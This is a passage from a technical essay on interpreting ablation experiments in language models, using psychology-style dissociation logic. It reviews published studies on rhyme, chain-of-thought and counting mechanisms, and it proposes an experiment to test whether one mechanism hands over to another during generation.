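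Statisticians call such a difference between differences an interaction. Loftus argued that if we know only that a score rises with the underlying quantity, we can trust an interaction only if it crosses over. The same limit applies to an S-shaped relation, such as the logistic function, because it steepens at the bottom and flattens at the top.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, refined his scheme into three kinds. A monotone rescaling, one that never changes which of two scores is higher, can make a removable interaction disappear. It can't do this to a nonremovable one. A borderline nonremovable interaction is one where two of the scores are exactly equal. Here is an invented example of each, using steps at which the intact model has the same margin:

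| Effects before (A, B) | Effects after (A, B) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 0.8 | 0.9, 2.5 | nonremovable |
| 3.0, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.4 | removable |
| 3.0, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6 | borderline nonremovable |

In the top row, ablating A does more harm than ablating B before the step and less harm after it. Rescaling the harm, even differently at each step, would not remove this reversal, because it depends only on comparing two ablations of the same token. In the middle row, ablating A does more harm both before and after the step, and the scale alone could explain why the gap shrinks.

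The bottom row is borderline because its interpretation depends on the two later effects being equal, which is as hard to establish as a "no effect" cell. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that a condition that is too easy or too hard can make two scores look equal when they aren't.

Researchers rarely check for this. In the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions of this two-by-two form and classified only four as nonremovable.

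An experimenter who can read the logits has an advantage over a psychologist, because the relation between margin and probability is known. Loftus exempts cases where researchers know the exact function, since they can convert their data and analyse the underlying quantity directly. The margin is therefore the natural score for studying what the model uses, but the probability may be more relevant to someone who only cares whether modifying A will change the text.

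### What a crossing does and doesn't rule out

If the effects of ablating A and B cross, the balance between the two mechanisms must have changed during generation. In a constant mixture where A always supplies 60% of the margin and B 40%, ablating A would do more harm at every step, no matter how predictable the tokens are.

A crossing of the two curves doesn't show that A has stopped contributing. A cross-fade produces a crossing, and so does a model that moves from 70% A to 70% B and stays there. The curves can cross even if A's contribution never changes. Suppose A adds 4 to the margin throughout, while B adds nothing before the step and 6 after it. B overtakes A, but the model uses A as much as before. The crossing curves that Kapl and colleagues found for function-vector heads and induction heads are closer to this pattern than to a handover.

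Shallice's grades of dissociation help describe how far A's contribution has fallen. For ablations, "normal" performance means an effect within the negligible range the experimenter fixed in advance. If A's effect on the margin falls from 4.0 to 0.1, the dissociation is classical. A fall from 4.0 to 1.0 is a strong dissociation, and a fall from 2.2 to 1.8 is only a trend. Two classical dissociations in opposite directions fit a handover, while two strong ones fit a mixture in which A contributes more before the step and B contributes more after it.

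The grade depends, though, on whether the effect is scored by margin or by log probability. Suppose B joins while A stays, and ablating A lowers the margin from 4 to 0 before the step and from 8 to 4 after it. A's effect on the margin is 4 both times, so there is no dissociation on that score. A's effect on log probability falls from 0.675 to 0.018, which would count as a classical dissociation if effects up to 0.2 are treated as negligible.

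### Plotting one ablation against the other

A state-trace plot doesn't require choosing a scale, because it uses only the order of the scores. For ablations, each point can represent one step, with the model's score when A is ablated on the horizontal axis and its score when B is ablated on the vertical axis.

If the balance between A and B is constant and only the difficulty of the tokens varies, both scores rise and fall together and the points lie on a rising curve. If A hands over to B and the difficulty stays the same, one score rises as the other falls, and the points lie on a falling curve. If both the difficulty and the balance change, they may fit neither. Suppose that the intact margin is sometimes 3 and sometimes 6, and that A supplies two thirds of it before the step and one third after:

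| | Margin with A ablated | Margin with B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Before, harder token | 1 | 2 |
| Before, easier token | 2 | 4 |
| After, harder token | 2 | 1 |
| After, easier token | 4 | 2 |

Both scores rise between the two "before" rows, but one rises and the other falls between the two "easier" rows. No single curve fits all four points, so something other than difficulty must have changed.

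A perfect handover gives a single downward-sloping curve, because one quantity (the weight on A) determines both scores. Psychologists usually read a single curve as a sign that one process may be enough to explain the data, but that would be a mistake here, so the slope matters more than the number of curves. The plot also doesn't show the order of the steps or whether a change was sudden.

With few points, almost any pattern will fit a single curve. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* (Jarvis, Keage and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed two well-known dissociations between working out what people think and what they feel. In one, people with psychopathy and people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex were worse than healthy people at judging feelings but not beliefs. The other compared young adults with two groups of older adults. Neither result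 departed significantly from a single curve, but one had five points and the other only three. Jarvis and colleagues then tested 114 older adults under 20 conditions, and the points clearly departed from a single curve in all three comparisons. Plotting every step separately is therefore better than averaging all the steps before the candidate step into one point and all those after it into another.

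### Removing more and more heads

So far, A has been either intact or fully ablated. A dose curve shows the effect of removing some of its heads at a time. Suppose that A consists of 20 heads and supplies a margin of 8. The table compares two ways in which the heads might work together:

| Heads removed | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin if each head adds 0.4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
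| Probability | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| Margin if any 10 heads are enough | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.500 |

Independent contributions give a straight line in the margin, while redundancy within A gives a flat stretch followed by a drop. But the two rows of probabilities have much the same shape, changing little for the first ten heads and falling steeply at the end, so a threshold in a probability curve is not evidence of redundancy.

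The experimenter can then compare the dose curves for A before and after the candidate step. After a handover, the later curve should stay flat even with all 20 heads removed. If A still supplies half as much as before, the later curve should be a straight line with half the slope of the earlier one. A comparison at a single dose can't show the shape of the curves, and it may mislead. In Pythia-410M, for example, the ratio between the effects of changing direction and changing length depended on the strength of the damage. If the later curve is flat up to 20 heads but falls when the experimenter removes more, the list of A's heads may be too short, unless removing the same number of random heads does as much harm.

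Dose curves can also reveal a change in A's contribution when nothing crosses and the experimenter doesn't trust the scale. Loftus describes a check called double cancellation, which needs at least three levels of each variable. The probabilities below come from one of his invented examples, with new labels:

| Heads removed | Step 8 | Step 9 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
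| 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column falls from top to bottom, so nothing crosses. Perhaps A contributes the same amount at each step, and the tokens are simply getting easier. If so, the damage from removing heads and the gain from easier tokens should add up on some underlying scale:

1. The model does better at step 9 with no heads removed (0.70) than at step 10 with ten removed (0.65). So removing ten heads costs more than the model gains between steps 9 and 10.
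2. It does better at step 8 with ten removed (0.45) than at step 9 with twenty removed (0.35). So removing another ten costs more than the model gains between steps 8 and 9.
3. Removing all twenty must then cost more than the model gains between steps 8 and 10. The intact model at step 8 should therefore do better than the fully ablated model at step 10.

But 0.50 is less than 0.55, so no increasing scale can make the effects add up, and A's contribution must differ between steps. In practice, the difference in each of the three comparisons has to be larger than the noise, which takes a lot of prompts when two probabilities are as close as 0.50 and 0.55.

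### From pattern to conclusion

In the table below, effects are on the margin unless noted otherwise, and the experimenter is assumed to have already used random heads, held the text fixed and checked for carry-over.

| Observed pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| In individual prompts, A's effect drops from large to negligible at one step, and B's does the reverse | Handover |
| The averages change gradually, but each prompt switches once, at its own step | Handover at a step that varies between prompts |
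| Individual prompts switch back and forth | The model alternates between A and B, with no single handover |
| In individual prompts, A's effect shrinks to negligible over several steps while B's grows | Cross-fade |
| The curves cross, and A's effect shrinks but remains well above negligible | A mixture that has shifted towards B |
| A's effect is steady and B's grows | B has joined A, even if the curves cross |
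| Both effects are steady or rise and fall in proportion, and the joint effect is their sum | Constant mixture |
| Neither ablation does harm alone, but both together do | Redundancy. Which mechanism the model normally uses cannot be decided without holding the other at its normal output |
| A's effect disappears on probability but not on the margin | A still contributes, and the tokens have become easier |
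| The averages change gradually, and the single-prompt effects are too noisy to classify | Cannot be decided between a cross-fade and scattered switches |
| The interval for A's later effect includes both negligible and substantial values | Cannot be decided between a handover and a mixture |
| Neither ablation does harm, alone or together | Cannot be decided. Another mechanism may do the work, or the damage may be too weak to detect |

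## Has a handover during generation been demonstrated?

No published experiment on a language model appears to show all four results of a temporal double dissociation. Researchers have found a sharp switch between positions in a prompt, and that different ways of counting use different heads. Neither result comes from disabling two mechanisms before and after the same step. The closest match comes from a tiny model that counts letters.

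### A switch between layers

Ma and Rui found the sharpest switch with rhyming couplets in Gemma-3-27B, one of 14 models they tested. In one pair of prompts, the first line ends in "fright" and the swapped-in state comes from the same line ending in "fear". After one successful swap at the rhyme word, the second line ended in "appear".

Around layer 30, the place where a swap works moves from the rhyme word to the line break. The success rate at the line break peaks at 63%, with a wide 95% interval of 48% to 78% because the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. Ma and Rui also tried steering, which adds the average difference between two rhymes to the model's state. Steering produced the same shift, with success rates of 85–95% at the line break in layers 30 to 40.

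Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no crossing with either method. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

To find out how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma, Ma and Rui ranked attention heads by how much of their attention at the line break goes to the rhyme word. For three heads, the share was at least 95%. Swapping the output of any single head had no effect on the rhyme, and swapping the top three together had almost none, but swapping the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples.

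A stricter test isolated the path through these heads:

1. Run the original line with only the rhyme word's state swapped, and record what each head outputs at the line break.
2. Run the original line again with nothing swapped except those recorded outputs.

Intervening on five attention heads changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the rate for swapping the whole state at the line break. Intervening on more heads was less effective (47% with ten and 32% with fifteen), and random sets of heads had no effect.

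This is good evidence that five heads copy the rhyme to the line break, where later steps can use it. But the change is across layers and positions, not generation steps. The model writes the rhyme only once, on average about eight tokens after the line break. No earlier output depends on the rhyme, so there would be nothing to measure in the "before" cells. Swapping the state at words in the second line never changed the rhyme, so there is no sign that the information moves again while the model writes.

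Swapping also shows only that information at a position can change the output, while ablation tests whether the model needs that information. Ma and Rui replaced the rhyme word's state with zeros as a control, but they scored it by how often the second line rhymed with the other word, "fear" in the example. Zeros contain no information about "fear", so the near-zero score doesn't show whether the line stopped rhyming with "fright". Ma and Rui caution that the state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when someone artificially inserts a different one.

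To settle this, one could zero the five heads at the line break and count how many second lines still rhyme with the first. If the rhyme survived, Gemma could probably still get it directly from the rhyme word. The existing data weakly suggest that it can, because replacing every layer at the line break changed the rhyme in 67% of samples, compared with 85% at the rhyme word. With only five pairs of prompts, though, the gap could be noise.

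### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

Written reasoning seems a more natural place to look for a handover, since the model first works through a problem and then states an answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) used 32 maths word problems to look for heads that support this reasoning in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B.

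They took each head's output at each token of the model's written reasoning and inserted it into a run without reasoning, just before the answer. For each problem, they selected about twelve heads whose outputs moved the answer probabilities closest to those the model gives after reasoning. They then zeroed these heads at every generated token. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model solved:

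| Heads zeroed | With reasoning | Answering directly | Bare calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected heads | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Equally many random heads | 12 | 5 | 11 |

One problem was to find how many tiles of 4 square feet would cover a floor of 2 by 12 feet. The intact model calculated an area of 24, divided by 4 and wrote "The answer is 6". With the selected heads zeroed, the model wrote "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" over and over and never reached "The answer is".

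The ablated model made reasoning errors as well as failing to answer, so this isn't clear evidence of half a handover, in which the model would need the heads for the answer but not for the reasoning. Before the loop began, it had written that 2 times 12 is 12. In another problem it started dividing 24 planks among 6 friends, confusing the question with the prompt's worked example about cookies. Even if the reasoning had been sound, the loop might have caused the missing answer, since a model that keeps repeating a line never gets as far as answering. Dura and colleagues ablated the heads throughout free generation, so their results can't separate these explanations.

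The heads aren't specific to reasoning either. Zeroing them also ruined most bare calculations such as 28 − 15, and Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads support several overlapping functions. Some of the damage may come from zeroing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. When the researchers selected heads by their response to random activations, zeroing those heads left only 4 or 9 problems solved with reasoning, depending on the selection measure. They also chose the heads separately for each problem and zeroed them on that same problem, so performance might drop less on new problems.

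An experimenter could fill the "after" cell for these heads by giving the model the intact run's reasoning up to "The answer is", ablating the heads only from that point on, and measuring the probability of "6". Filling the "before" cell would require ablating the heads during the reasoning, again with the text held fixed. The other row would still be empty because the study has no second mechanism.

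### Two ways of counting

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) do report two mechanisms in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They scattered records such as "Seoul received a score of 86" through long passages of essays and asked models how many records there were. When models had to answer at once, median accuracy in passages of 1,000 tokens, across 12 models or pairs of models, fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and zero with twenty. Letting a model write out its reasoning, which mostly meant listing the records, raised its average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

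Different heads seem to do the work in each case. When a model answers at once, some heads attend to many records together from the token just before the number. Shan and colleagues call this broad retrieval and score it as

broad score = attention on all records × effective number of records attended to ÷ number of records

A head that spreads 60% of its attention evenly over ten records scores 0.6. If it put the same 60% on one record, it would score 0.06. When a model writes a list, other heads attend mostly to the next record to be listed. This is targeted retrieval, and its score is the share of attention on that record.

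The researchers zeroed the highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with passages of about 10,000 tokens:

| | Answering at once | Writing a list |
|---|---|---|
| Heads zeroed | broad (32 in Qwen, 6 in Gemma) | targeted (128 in Qwen, 6 in Gemma) |
| When | only at the token before the count | from the last lookup to the end of the output |
| Test material | 100 passages with 1–5 records | 10 lists with 4–10 records |
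| Effect | count changes by 54.5% and 24.7% of its true value | failures to list the next record rise by 60 and 80 points |
| Random heads | 4.0% and 6.0% | 10 and 6.7 points |

Both sets of heads matter where the researchers tested them. But the columns differ in outcome, test material and how long the ablation lasts, so the effects can't be compared directly. The effects also come from separate runs, and a model could use one method for immediate answers and another for lists without switching during either. Even an ordinary double dissociation would need two results that Shan and colleagues don't report: the effect of zeroing the broad heads during a list, and the effect of zeroing the targeted heads during an immediate answer.

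In Gemma, the first of those would probably do harm, because head 5 in layer 30 belongs to both sets. When that head alone was zeroed, the model could list the next record in only one case out of ten. An experimenter would have to remove it from the broad set before using the two sets as A and B.

When the model answers immediately, a change over layers much like the one in the couplets also occurs before it writes the count. Shan and colleagues replaced the records with ordinary text, then restored the original internal states at those positions. Restoring them in the first layer reduced the error in the count by about half of the true count, but restoring them beyond layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma reduced it by less than 5%. By the last layer, the count depended on the state at the token before the number. Copying that state from another passage made Qwen give the other passage's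 count in 23 of 24 cases and Gemma in all 26.

### From the list to the total

A more promising candidate step is the point in a single run with a list where the model stops listing and gives the total. When the targeted heads were zeroed from the last lookup onwards, both models got the total wrong every time. This doesn't fill the "A after" cell, because a missed record alone could have made the total wrong.

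A smaller ablation partly avoids this problem. With 64 heads zeroed instead of 128, Qwen still found the last record in at least nine of ten cases but never gave the right total. Zeroing random sets of 64 heads left 87% of totals correct, so some of the targeted heads seem to matter after the lookup as well. The error could still have arisen anywhere between the record and the total, for instance if the model failed to end its list.

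Instead of disabling heads, Shan and colleagues also tested what the model reads at each stage, by setting its internal vectors to zero at chosen positions. They did this at both stages only in a four-layer transformer that they trained from scratch. Its task was to count certain letters in scrambled passages of Shakespeare by listing each one and then giving the total. The text stayed fixed when they blanked positions, and the table shows accuracy on 100 passages:

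| Blanked positions | Next letter in the list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% |
| Target letters in the passage | 21% | 95% |
| The list written so far | 79% | 59% |

The effects cross over between the two stages. While the model is listing, blanking the passage lowers accuracy by 75 points and blanking the list lowers it by 17. When the model gives the total, blanking the passage has no effect and blanking the list lowers accuracy by 36 points. Three of these four results match a handover from reading the passage to reading the list. The exception is the 17-point drop, since the list should have no effect until the model needs the total. That drop is an underestimate, because the list was still empty for 30 of the passages. In the other 70, blanking the list lowered accuracy from 94% to 70%, presumably because the model uses the list to keep track of which letter comes next.

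However, blanking positions removes information rather than a mechanism, so the same heads could read the passage at one step and the list at the next, without one set taking over from another. The task also forces the change from passage to list, because the next letter isn't in the list yet, while the total can be counted from the list alone. The result comes from one training run, and accuracy can stay at 95% even if the margin between the correct answer and the alternatives shrinks.

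Shan and colleagues ablated one head of this small model at a single stage, zeroing it only at the listed letters. Accuracy on the total fell from 95% to 45%, and the share of completely correct lists fell from 87% to 39%. The wrong totals may therefore come mostly from errors in the lists that carry over through the text.

The large models give similar results for the total. With a finished list in place, blanking the records in the passage left accuracy at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma, while blanking the written reasoning cut it to 1% and 15%. Whether blanking the records has an effect depends on the format, though. When the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning and asked for a bulleted list, blanking the records reduced correct totals from 100 to 91 out of 100 in Qwen, and from 79 to 62 in Gemma.

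The list also guides each lookup in the large models, as in the small one. Shan and colleagues copied the internal state of a list item onto the item before it. When they copied the state of the fourth item onto the third, for example, the model usually skipped the fourth record and listed the fifth. The intervention worked in 24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma, and the model then almost always continued correctly from the new place.

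### The cells side by side

The last row of the table is the comparison of function-vector heads and induction heads by Kapl and colleagues.

| Experiment | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplets (A reads the rhyme word, B the line break) | not tested by ablation | not tested by ablation | not tested by ablation | not tested by ablation |
| Reasoning heads (A only) | harm, but not separated by window | harm, but not separated by window | no B | no B |
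| Counting heads (A targeted, B broad) | harm | unclear, because the ablation began earlier | not tested | harm, but only in runs without a list |
| Small counting model (A is the passage, B the list) | harm | no effect on accuracy | some harm | harm |
| Function-vector heads (A) and induction heads (B) | harm | harm | harm | harm |

Only the last two rows have a result in every cell. One concerns sources of information in a toy model, and the other a mixture whose balance shifts. Quirke's prompt head and answer head can't share a row because they belong to different models.

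### The smallest experiment that would fill the gaps

The counting task needs the least extra work. An experimenter could ask Qwen3-8B to list the cities in a passage, without their scores, and then give the total. Correct lists should be easy to collect, because the model followed a similar instruction perfectly on 297 of 300 passages.

The targeted heads can serve as A. The heads that attend to the finished list would suit B better than the broad heads, which attend to the records in the passage, because those records are hardly needed once the list is complete. They can be found by calculating the broad score at the token before the total, using the listed cities instead of the records. If A has 128 heads and B has 32, choosing both at random from Qwen's 1,152 heads would give an overlap of three or four heads on average. A much larger overlap would be a reason to doubt that A and B are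 separate mechanisms.

The text would stay fixed, using lists that the intact model wrote for new passages. The experimenter would ablate A and B separately in two places:

- at the pass that predicts the next city, scoring the margin between the right city and another city from the passage
- at the pass that predicts the total, scoring the margin between the right number and a neighbouring one

Each ablation lasts for one pass, so damage from the list can't carry over to the total. Adding a matched random set for each of the four ablations would make eight conditions besides the intact model. Ablating A and B together would also be worthwhile, because Shan and colleagues noticed that after they zeroed a few of Qwen's targeted heads, other heads in later layers attended more to the next record, which could be self-repair.

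Ten lists were enough to show a rise of 60 points in failures, but they wouldn't be enough to show that an effect is absent. Suppose that effects vary between passages with a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier invented example of an equivalence test, and that anything between −0.2 and 0.2 is negligible. If the true effect is zero, the number of passages that gives a "no effect" cell a 90% chance of passing is

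(2 × 1.645 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 173

I expect a null result to be hardest to get in the "B before" cell, because both the small model and the large ones use the list to find their place. If B's heads provide that information, the result will be a single dissociation at best.

Even four perfect results could come from a change in what the model must do to predict the text. Two additions to the fixed text would test for this. Halfway through the list, the experimenter could insert "That makes four so far", where predicting "four" requires counting before the list ends. After the total, they could insert "Seoul received a score of 86", where the score is available only in the passage. If ablating B harms the prediction of "four" and ablating A harms the prediction of "86", the model simply uses whichever heads it needs to predict the next token.
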